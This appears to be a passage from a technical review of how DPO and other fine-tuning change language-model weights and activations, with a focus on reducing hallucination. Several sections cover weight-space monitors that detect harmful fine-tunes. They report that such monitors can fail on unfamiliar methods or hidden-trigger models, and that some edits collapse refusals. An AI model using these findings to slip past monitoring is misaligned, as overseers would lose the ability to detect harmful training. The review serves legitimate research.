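But 39% of the entries in that update were exactly zero, because both checkpoints stored the same bf16 value. Altaf simulated the rounding error and found that only 13% of the update's singular values exceeded the largest one that rounding alone could produce. The whole stage changed the weights by 0.4% of their size, compared with 9.8% for the SFT stage before it. Rounding adds many weak directions, which inflate a count of directions but hardly affect stable rank, so the low stable rank probably reflects a few real directions, though Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from it.

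In OLMo 2, a rank measure looked plausible even though the comparison was wrong. The main published version of the base model was not the parent of the SFT model, and the cosine between their weights was 0.00. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the true SFT update. An easy way to catch this mistake is to check the cosine between the full sets of weights.

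### Identifying the training objective from an adapter

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reached a seemingly opposite result. He made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tried to identify from the weights alone how he had made each one. Ten "healthy" adapters came from SFT on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, eight from DPO with the harmlessness labels reversed, and six from DPO with the helpfulness labels reversed. He built ten more without training, by writing differences between activations directly into the adapter. The other four came from an earlier pilot.

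For each adapter, Paul measured the size and shape of the update in every layer, and how closely its leading directions matched those of the average healthy adapter. He then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to separate the groups. He evaluated it by AUC, the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

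The AUC was 1.00 for every pair of groups he compared, including the two kinds of DPO. The classifier relied mostly on directions, whose average coefficients were ten times as large as those for shape and thirty times as large as those for size. In a separate analysis of the raw DPO updates, the main axis of variation separated the two objectives perfectly and was unrelated to the length of training.

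Paul's classifier may have picked up the subject matter of the training data rather than the preference itself, because the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs used to train the two DPO groups contain different prompts and answers. Altaf's runs show that this could happen. On SmolLM2-360M, the leading directions of two runs overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 when the runs used the same kind of data, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 when they used different kinds.

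Every healthy adapter came from SFT, and none of the 38 came from DPO on the original labels. The classifier could therefore separate "healthy" from "drifted" adapters by recognising DPO, without detecting harm.

The test sets were also tiny, with only five adapters for the comparison between the two DPO objectives. If three came from one group and two from the other, the AUC is based on six pairwise comparisons, and random scores would get all six right one time in ten. Paul also suggests that the query matrices carry less information about the objective than the value matrices, because the AUC was 0.50 for the query matrices and 0.83 for the value matrices. With six comparisons, those AUCs correspond to three and five correct.

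The test adapters were also not very independent of the training ones. Paul used 200 training pairs, the same random seed and the same settings for the DPO runs, and varied the number of steps from 50 to 2,000. At eight pairs per step, 2,000 steps is 80 passes through the data. So adapters in the same group probably came from shorter and longer versions of nearly the same run.

### When the classifier met another method

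A classifier trained to separate DPO adapters from healthy ones failed on the adapters built from activations. It gave all of them lower drift scores than any DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a monitor for DPO adapters can't be relied on for other methods and might even rate the adapters they produce as safe.

This failure is hard to interpret because the adapters made the model produce incoherent, repetitive text at every strength Paul tried. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked 99.4% of the responses as unsafe, but GPT-4o found none of 300 harmful. Without the second judge, Paul would have reported a large increase in harmful behaviour when the model was actually broken. A working adapter made by another method might have given a different result.

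The harmlessness-reversed DPO adapters became more harmful. They complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, against 11.2% for the healthy ones, and GPT-4o's ratings rose by a similar amount. Compliance increased with the number of training steps. The helpfulness-reversed adapters also got drift scores near the maximum but complied with only 15.3%, so the score doesn't measure how harmful an adapter is. The reported correlation of 0.72 between drift score and compliance mostly reflects the gap between the healthy adapters and the rest.

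Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, partly controlled for differences in the training texts. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order with the same seed, and changed only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. They then compared each model's weight update with average updates from earlier runs of known types, using inner products, which keep both direction and sign.

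This separated the matched models with an AUC of 0.99, averaged over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A baseline using spectral statistics like Paul's reached 0.68, and the size of the update alone reached 0.74. Training to comply and training to refuse therefore change the weights differently, and the difference is mainly in the signed direction of the update.

The training was SFT, so the answers in each matched pair were different texts, and the refusals followed a fixed template. DPO with swapped labels would be a stricter test, because both runs would see the same words. Bao and colleagues' method also performed poorly on an unfamiliar kind of training. Its AUC was 0.23 on models with a hidden trigger for toxic answers, and rose to 0.72 after the researchers added reference runs of that kind.

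### Subtracting opposed fine-tunes

An alternative to measuring an update's shape is to train one copy of a model towards a behaviour and a second copy away from it, then subtract one set of weights from the other. Any change that both runs share cancels out. Adding the remaining difference to a model's weights shows whether it affects behaviour.

Researchers tried combining model weights to reduce hallucination before DPO existed. *CaPE* (2021) trained "experts" on clean summaries of news articles and "anti-experts" on summaries containing hallucinations, then combined their weights with those of a base model. By the measures used to select the training data, the anti-experts hallucinated more than the base model, and all but one of the experts hallucinated less. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023) explains that only subtracting an anti-expert's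 weights could also remove some of the model's ability to summarise, and that adding the expert's weights is meant to compensate.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, applied the idea to DPO. From the same SFT model, they ran DPO once with the original labels and once with every label swapped. The preference vector is the difference between the two results:

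$$\phi = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

One method makes a vector for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then adds both to the SFT model. A user can strengthen or weaken either preference by multiplying its vector by a constant, without retraining the model.

Reversing the preference labels partly reversed the weight update. The cosine between the two updates was between −0.47 and −0.71, depending on the model and the preference, where −1 would mean exact opposites. If the two updates are equally long, each splits into a part they share and a part that changes sign with the labels. The sign-changing part accounts for (1 − cosine)/2 of the squared length, or between 73% and 86%. The labels therefore had a large effect on the direction of the update, which measures that ignore sign would miss.

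That doesn't prove the model learned a general preference. At the start of training, when the reward margin is zero, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient. Even if the labels were random, a run on those labels and a run on their reverse would still begin in opposite directions. Subtraction removes what the runs share but keeps whatever they learned about individual pairs, along with any general preference. Only a test on new prompts can show whether the remainder is useful.

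Liang and colleagues ran such tests with prompts from several datasets. The scores below come from models trained to predict human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better. "Positive only" means the researchers added the updates from the original labels without subtracting those from the reversed labels.

| Model | Helpfulness, positive only | Helpfulness, subtracted | Harmlessness, positive only | Harmlessness, subtracted |
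| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

Subtraction improved every score, but cancelling the shared change may not be the reason. Given the cosines above, the difference between two equally long updates is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one, so subtraction also moved the model further. Changing an update's length can by itself change accuracy. When Altaf shrank a released model's whole post-training update to about three quarters of its size, the model's GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Scaling the positive-only update to the same length as the difference could separate the two explanations.

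The method had side effects, including refusals of harmless factual questions. With both vectors added, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10.1% of these questions, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 6.5% and 6.7% for two versions of DPO that trained on both preferences at once. Adding both vectors gave refusal rates of 16.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 26.3% for Mistral-7B. Two reinforcement learning methods led to more refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, at 18.9% and 21.2%. On the same model, scores on a test of everyday knowledge held up as long as the vectors weren't scaled too far.

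Liang and colleagues also made an honesty vector from pairs that favour recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. Added to Llama-3.2-3B along with the first two vectors, it raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35. It raised helpfulness too, but lowered the score for psychological support. Adding a fourth vector, for psychological support, lowered the honesty score to −0.07. The honesty score measures how closely the answers resemble the preferred ones in the honesty data, so it could rise because the model expresses doubt more often, even if it makes no fewer false statements.

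*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same subtraction to two small fine-tunes, one on examples of a behaviour and one on examples of its opposite, rather than to DPO runs with swapped labels. The paper uses this method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It reports that, before damaging general abilities, the method often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations. However, the paper checks for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

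They also used the method for monitoring, by building an "evil" direction in weight space and measuring how closely other fine-tuning updates aligned with it. They found preliminary evidence that this comparison can detect training that makes a model broadly misaligned, even if the model never misbehaves during testing. As in Bao and colleagues' work, the comparison distinguishes updates that point along the direction from those that point the opposite way.

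### How far the results agree

The findings appear to conflict mostly because the studies use different measures. Altaf found that the overall shape and unsigned directions of the update barely distinguish training on real preferences from training on half-swapped ones. Paul's classifier relied mostly on directions in individual layers. In his pilot, the average size and shape measures after 600 steps of DPO were within 4% of the healthy adapters' values, although the models' behaviour differed most at that point, which suggests that averages can mislead. The subtraction experiments changed behaviour using the signed difference between updates, which Altaf's measures don't capture.

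Paul's pilot is harder to reconcile with Altaf's control. Shape measures alone perfectly separated its two DPO objectives, though it had only six adapters. The different texts or Paul's much longer training on far fewer pairs might explain this result. Repeating the pilot with swapped labels on the same texts would show whether the preference contributed anything.

The most useful experiment for hallucination, which none of these studies ran, would combine the control with subtraction. A developer could run DPO on pairs that differ in factual accuracy, run it again with every label reversed, and subtract the second set of weights from the first. Repeating this with random labels and their exact reverse would give a second difference vector from the same texts, which the developer could scale to the same length. If only the vector from the accurate labels reduced false statements on new questions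 without reducing correct answers, the reduction would have to come from the information in the labels, not from the texts or the size of the update.

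## Interventions on neurons and activations

The subtraction experiments changed a model's weights and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Researchers can test activations the same way to find out whether a particular group of neurons, or a direction in the activations, produces the effect of a DPO run. Comparing activations before and after training can't show this, because training changes nearly all of them and many of the changes may be unrelated to the behaviour.

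### Patching and steering

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The feed-forward part's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here x is the input and f is a function such as GELU. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron i, $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron whose value vector points towards the vector for a swear word makes that word more likely when its activation is positive.

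Suppose such a neuron has an average activation of 2 before DPO and 0.5 afterwards, and the model now swears less. Activation patching tests whether the fall in activation caused the fall in swearing, since DPO might have reduced swearing in some other way. The researcher runs the original model with this activation set to 0.5 and the weights unchanged, then counts the swear words. If the count doesn't fall, the change in this neuron isn't enough to explain the effect. The researcher can also run the DPO model with the activation set back to 2. If swearing returns, the fall in activation was necessary for the reduction.

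The two tests can give different results. If either of two neurons can produce the swear word by itself, silencing one of them in the original model does not stop the word from appearing, but reactivating one in the DPO model brings it back.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where h is the vector at some layer and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of texts, as in the method called contrastive activation addition. If steering changes the behaviour, moving the activations in that direction is enough to cause the change. It doesn't follow that training worked the same way. A strong enough push in almost any direction will also disrupt a model, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length and a check that the text is still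 coherent.

### Bypassing toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools to study how DPO makes models produce less toxic text. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2 Medium's last-layer activations. The probe's weights form a vector that points in a "toxic" direction, and the researchers selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with it. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults.

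Steering the model away from these directions made its output less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the original model had a toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the probe vector from the last layer lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of a single neuron lowered it to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 preference pairs for DPO from Wikipedia prompts. The chosen text was the model's own continuation, and the rejected text was a continuation they had pushed towards toxicity using the probe. DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons' key and value vectors. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

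After tuning, the toxic neurons were active less often. In GPT-2, the residual stream had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region where their key vectors activate them. The shift came from many small changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most of their neurons had slightly negative activations, as GELU gives a small negative number for many negative inputs. If a value vector moves by −0.01 along some direction and its neuron's activation is −0.1, the change adds 0.001 in the positive direction, and a thousand such changes add 1.

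Llama-2-7B's feed-forward layers multiply each neuron's activation by a second number, called a gate. In this model, by contrast, both the activations and the gates of the toxic neurons were lower after DPO.

Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect in the DPO-trained GPT-2 by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made these neurons activate more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, with no loss of fluency. In Llama-2, switching eight gates back on raised the score from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the other factor raised it to 0.244. The score before DPO was 0.359, so these changes restored between a third and a half of the toxicity that DPO had removed.

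This is good evidence that DPO left the ability to produce toxic text in place, but weaker evidence that it works by silencing those neurons. Multiplying a key vector by ten may activate a neuron far more strongly than the original model ever did, which could overwhelm whatever change DPO made.

### Patching the toxic neurons alone

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested more directly whether DPO reduces toxicity mainly by silencing toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs and recorded each feed-forward neuron's average activation over the same 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then ran the original models with selected neurons fixed at their average post-DPO activations. If silencing were the main mechanism, fixing only the toxic neurons should reproduce most of the fall in toxicity.

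The table gives toxicity scores from an automatic classifier. The percentages show how much of DPO's effect each patch reproduced.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 (24%) | 0.488 (3%) | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |
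| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. A stricter definition, which counted only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, gave a range of 0.4% to 20%. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, which switched off the most toxic neurons instead, put their share at 31.8%. So the original account is partly right, but it leaves out most of what DPO does, especially in the newer models.

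To find the rest, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron whose contribution in the toxic direction had fallen. They sorted these into four groups by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO had lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away from it. Patching all four groups roughly matched DPO or surpassed it.

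The four neuron groups contain more than half of all the feed-forward neurons, about 239,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they are not a small, specialised circuit. The selection also makes the result less surprising, because Yang and colleagues kept every neuron that DPO had moved in the less toxic direction and left out the ones it had moved the other way. They suggest that this is why the patch reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models. Patching the omitted neurons increased toxicity, which at least shows that the probe's direction tracks something that causally affects toxicity.

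The percentages in the table are also not shares of a whole. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues patched the four groups one after another, each containing about a quarter of the neurons. Patching the first group lowered the toxicity score by 0.008, and the next three lowered it by a further 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The groups evidently interact, so the effect of patching one depends on what else has changed. The 256 toxic neurons might likewise matter more in combination with other changes than alone. Resetting them to their original activations in the DPO model would test this.

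In a second experiment, which didn't rely on knowing what DPO had changed, Yang and colleagues selected the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe or with its opposite. They lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity by 1% and raised those of the others by 1%, reversing the signs for negative activations. The resulting toxicity score matched DPO's in Llama and was lower than DPO's in the other three models, although the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations.

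Patching shows which activations carry the effect, but not which weights caused it. A neuron's activation depends on everything earlier in the network, including the attention layers, so the relevant weight changes could be far from the patched neurons. Both studies suggest that DPO makes small changes to many weights because the loss keeps the model close to its reference. Neither tested this explanation, and a short run with a low learning rate would keep the weights close to their starting values under almost any loss.

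Yang and colleagues expect similar groups when DPO trains a model to prefer factual text to misinformation. That may be harder to show, because false statements don't have a characteristic vocabulary as toxic text does. A neuron can promote swear words in every context, but no neuron could promote false years in general, since "1908" is the right answer to some questions and wrong for others.

### Does DPO add a single vector?

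Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO adds nearly the same vector to the final hidden state whatever the prompt, and that it therefore changes a model's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

Their derivation starts from the same fact as Razin and colleagues' explanation of likelihood displacement, that a token's logit is the inner product of the final hidden state h(x) and the token's own vector e. When the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens, the softmax's normalising term is the same for both and cancels:

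$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

This difference increases fastest when h(x) moves in the direction $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$. Raina and colleagues conclude from this that DPO pushes all hidden states in roughly one direction.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two general preference datasets. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the DPO model's. They then averaged these shifts to get one vector, v*, and computed the cosine between v* and each shift. Most cosines were between 0.92 and 0.96. The matrix of shifts had a second singular value that was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the shifts lay mostly along one direction.

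They also used the vector v* to steer both models. Subtracting it from the DPO model's hidden states almost completely undid the training, as measured by scores for toxicity and agreement with the preferences. Moving the original model's hidden states in the preferred direction improved the scores at first, but moving them too far made the answers drift off topic.

#### The derivation

The equation is correct, but Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note in *MetaSteer* that it covers one comparison between two tokens that follow the same text. For longer answers, it holds exactly only at the first position where the answers differ. They add that when the pair of tokens varies between examples, the equation doesn't imply a single direction shared by all of them.

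For the pair about Marie Curie, the direction is the vector for "1911" minus the vector for "1908" (treating each year as one token). For a pair about the capital of Australia, it might be "Canberra" minus "Sydney". There is no reason for these two directions to be similar. A shared direction would be more plausible if many pairs differed in the same way, for example if the chosen answers usually began with "I don't know" and the rejected ones with a confident statement.

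The equation isn't specific to DPO either, since it describes the output layer of any language model of this kind, before or after any training. In their conclusion, Raina and colleagues treat v* as the difference between two token vectors, but one average over many prompts can't equal that difference for every pair of tokens.

#### The cosines

The measured cosines could be right even if the derivation doesn't explain them. A cosine of 0.94 means the shared direction accounts for about 88% of a shift's squared length (0.94²). The rest of the shift is about a third as long as the whole, and it differs between prompts. Any correction to a particular fact would have to be mostly in this remaining part, because a vector that raises "1911" after a question about Marie Curie wouldn't help with a question about Australia.

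High cosines can also arise when training adds no new behavioural direction. Suppose the final hidden states for two prompts are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and training makes both 10% longer. The shifts are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and each has a cosine of 0.995 with their average because the hidden states already pointed in nearly the same direction.

Ruling out such explanations would require the same measurement on a model fine-tuned for something unrelated. Raina and colleagues report no such control, and other work suggests that it would also show a shared shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained by methods other than DPO for purposes such as inserting false facts, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. The study measured how fine-tuning changed middle-layer activations on the first few tokens of 10,000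 ordinary web texts, then averaged the differences. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

This shows that fine-tuning can leave a consistent, causally active shift without any preference pairs, though it doesn't refute the cosines in *D-STEER*, because the layer and the measure were different. The study attributes the shift to overfitting on data with a single theme, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it. A DPO run on a narrow set of factual pairs might therefore leave a strong shared shift that reflects their topic or format rather than their accuracy. Altaf's swapped-label control would help test this too, because it keeps the texts and removes the preference.

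#### The reversal

Undoing DPO by subtraction adds little to the evidence from the cosines, although it may seem like strong causal evidence. Subtracting each prompt's own shift from the DPO model's final hidden state restores the original hidden state, and therefore the original outputs. This is true by definition for any two models with the same output layer. If all the shifts are close to their average, subtracting the average must nearly restore the original outputs too.

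The same reasoning undermines the conclusion about belief. The model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so every change in its answers has to appear there, wherever in the network it began. Even if DPO had thoroughly revised what a model stores about Marie Curie, subtracting the resulting shift in the final hidden state after a question about her would bring back the old answer. Evidence about stored knowledge would have to come from earlier layers, or from asking for the same fact in many different ways.

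#### Shifts that depend on the context

Jafari and colleagues built their method, *MetaSteer*, on the assumption that a fixed vector is too limited. They use DPO to train small low-rank changes to the attention matrices. These changes are fixed after training, but they affect which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they can shift the activations differently in different contexts. The average shift agreed with a contrastive steering vector more closely for some behaviours than for others. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement is evidence only against that particular vector, and that another fixed vector might fit better.

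### Sparse features and style

Sparse autoencoders help researchers interpret directions in activation space. They express each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. These dictionary vectors, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as code syntax or flattery.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used such features to study what preference training rewards. They froze two Gemma 2 chat models and trained a small adapter at one layer of each. For every token, the adapter computes from the activations which features to strengthen or weaken. They trained it on UltraFeedback using SimPO, a method related to DPO that compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Fixed steering vectors reduced the loss much less than this adapter did, which is further evidence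 against one vector being enough, at least at a single layer.

A language model sorted the features using their text descriptions. "Alignment" features were about ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features were about formatting and punctuation. Its labels agreed only moderately with human labels. The adapter reduced alignment features' share of the active features by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one, and increased style features' share by 155% and 256%, respectively.

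Those figures are comparisons, and a feature can be active without affecting the loss, so Ferrao and colleagues also cancelled the adapter's changes to one category of features at a time and measured the loss again.

| Model | Loss without adapter | Full adapter | Alignment changes cancelled | Style changes cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

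In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes removed more than half of the improvement, while cancelling the alignment changes made almost no difference. The gap was narrower in the larger model. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one.

When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one. This suggests that training on a preference dataset can lower the loss by changing presentation without improving accuracy. That is a reason to keep chosen and rejected answers similar in length and formatting when the pairs are meant to reduce hallucination.

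However, the adapters badly damaged the models. The larger one won 34.7% of comparisons with a reference model's answers before training but only 0.2% with the adapter, and its score on GSM8K fell from 76% to zero. Blocking the style features raised these only to 5.6% and 19%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the adapter pushed style features to extremes. DPO compares the model with its reference throughout training, so it might not do the same. In the smaller model, ordinary SimPO training of all the weights also raised TruthfulQA to 61.4 without blocking style features.

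### Features that only look new

Researchers also use learned features to look for concepts that a model acquired during fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one activation for a given text but two vectors, one for rebuilding the original model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. A zero-length vector for the original model suggests that fine-tuning created the feature.

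Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. The standard crosscoder keeps its description sparse with a penalty proportional to the length of each feature's vectors, which can cause errors in two ways.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak feature entirely. Suppose a concept is present in both models, with strength 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the vector's length. The best length is then the true strength minus 0.1. The chat model's vector shrinks to 0.9 and the base model's to zero, so a concept that training only strengthened looks new.

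In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. One shared feature with two vectors can incur the same penalty as two separate features with one vector each, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

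To detect both errors, they calculated how much each feature marked as chat-only could help rebuild the base model's activations. A feature that training really created should not help. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, many of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder marked as chat-only failed this test. Another version, BatchTopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch instead of using a length penalty. Its chat-only features showed almost no sign of either error.

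The features that survived included several related to refusal and one that responds to false information. The last could be useful for studying hallucination, but it can't be attributed to DPO because Gemma's chat training wasn't an isolated DPO run. Minder and colleagues also noticed that activations were generally larger in the chat model. Such growth could produce parallel shifts like those in *D-STEER*.

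General growth also complicated the results of an unreviewed blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), which compared training stages of two open models, talkie and OLMo 3 7B. The final stage was DPO for talkie and reinforcement learning for OLMo. The post measured the distance between a model's activations for two versions of a prompt, such as one describing an emergency and a neutral one of the same length. This distance grew during training, but general growth could produce that increase even if training had not strengthened the model's representation of emergencies.

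A later check used contrasts unrelated to the behaviours under study. One of them, about transit, grew 4.09-fold between the base model and the final one, compared with 2.76-fold for the emergency contrast. The final stage had apparently amplified differences between texts in general. Another check removed three of the directions that best separated the prompts in talkie. None affected the model's compliance more than random directions did, and at one layer any random change of the same size moved the compliance rate by 16 to 27 percentage points. These figures are rough because they come from 50 prompts per contrast and a single seed, but both checks take little compute and apply equally to studies of DPO.

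### Hallucination and refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, which suggests that the two behaviours may be tied together inside the model. They first tried two existing methods of editing activations. One strengthens attention heads (units that work in parallel within each attention layer) linked to truthful answers, and the other shifts activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA and made harmful prompts succeed more often.

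Next, they trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter to give the wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The adapter can change its layer's output along only one direction, so multiplying that change by a negative number pushes the model away from those answers. The table shows the results on held-out questions and on two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and StrongReject.

| Multiplier | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Harmful answers, StrongReject (%) |
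| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (no adapter) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At −2, the model was slightly more accurate and still refused nearly all harmful requests, but every larger gain in accuracy came with a collapse in refusals. The stronger interventions may reduce refusals whatever their direction, so the lower rows need to be compared with the figures for a random direction of equal strength.

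Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cause by switching off attention heads one at a time and measuring how the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to the same question changed. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 2 and the right answer's by 0.5, the head's score is 1.5. A positive score means the head favours the wrong answer. They used the same procedure to find heads that favour refusing harmful requests over complying.

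The two sets of heads overlapped, and pushing the model towards truthfulness weakened the heads responsible for refusal. When the researchers patched the 20 heads that ranked highest on both measures, harmful prompts succeeded much more often, which confirms that those heads support refusal. The evidence that they also promote false answers comes from switching off single heads. Measuring accuracy after patching all 20 would test this more directly. As a remedy, Mahmoud and colleagues propose using sparse features to find the directions involved in refusal, then preventing fine-tuning from changing them.

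These results are a reason to test refusals of harmful requests after any DPO run on factual pairs, but they aren't evidence that such runs weaken refusal, because none of the training was DPO. The effect on refusal could also depend on which answers are treated as truthful in the training data. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used two kinds of question for hallucination. In one, the false answer contains invented information. In the other, the question contains a falsehood, and the truthful answer is to reject the question as invalid. Training on the second kind rewards something close to a refusal, so it might strengthen refusals.

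Whether a model can learn to abstain may depend on how it represents its errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on a model's knowledge of the subject from false answers that don't. An example of the first kind would be dating Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1903, the year she won her first. An example of the second would be inventing a birthplace for an obscure person. In the models' activations, errors that don't draw on knowledge form a distinct cluster, while errors that do are much more varied.

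The study then fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that led to one kind of error while still answering 1,000 that it got right. After training on errors without a basis in knowledge, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those where its errors came from real associations. When trained on the second kind instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. This was supervised training with fixed refusal phrases, but DPO on pairs that favour "I don't know" would start from the same activations, so it would probably reduce invented answers about obscure subjects more easily than plausible mistakes about familiar ones.

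## Trials of DPO against hallucination

Several groups have run DPO on pairs of answers that differ in factual accuracy and found that the models usually make fewer false statements after training. The size of the reduction depends heavily on who wrote the answers, and some of it comes from models saying less.

### Making a factuality pair

A professional needs about nine minutes to check one short biography by hand, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a language model. GPT-3.5 then split every answer into short, single-fact claims, and a small fact-checking model compared each claim with a Wikipedia article. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that the article supports.

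Suppose a model writes two short biographies of Marie Curie, which make these claims:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | Grew up in Warsaw; moved to Paris in 1891; won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 | Died in London | 3/4 |
| Answer B | Grew up in Warsaw; discovered polonium | Won her second Nobel Prize in 1908; died in Vienna | 2/4 |

Answer A has the higher score, so it becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The pair doesn't fully separate true claims from false ones, because A contains a false claim and B contains two true ones. The score also ignores how many claims each answer contains. An answer consisting of one true claim would score 100%, so *Factuality on Demand* (2026) also reports the total number of facts.

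Tian and colleagues also tried a way of scoring claims that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?", and a language model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer, so if 12 answers are 1911, six are 1903 and two are 1908, the claim scores 0.6. The biography's score is the average over its claims.

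Under this rule, the true claim about 1911 and the false claim about 1908 get the same score because both lead to the same question. The score measures the model's confidence about a subject, regardless of what the biography said about it. Training on these pairs may therefore teach a model to keep to subjects on which its confidence is high, and the pairs can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently.

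### Biographies and medical answers

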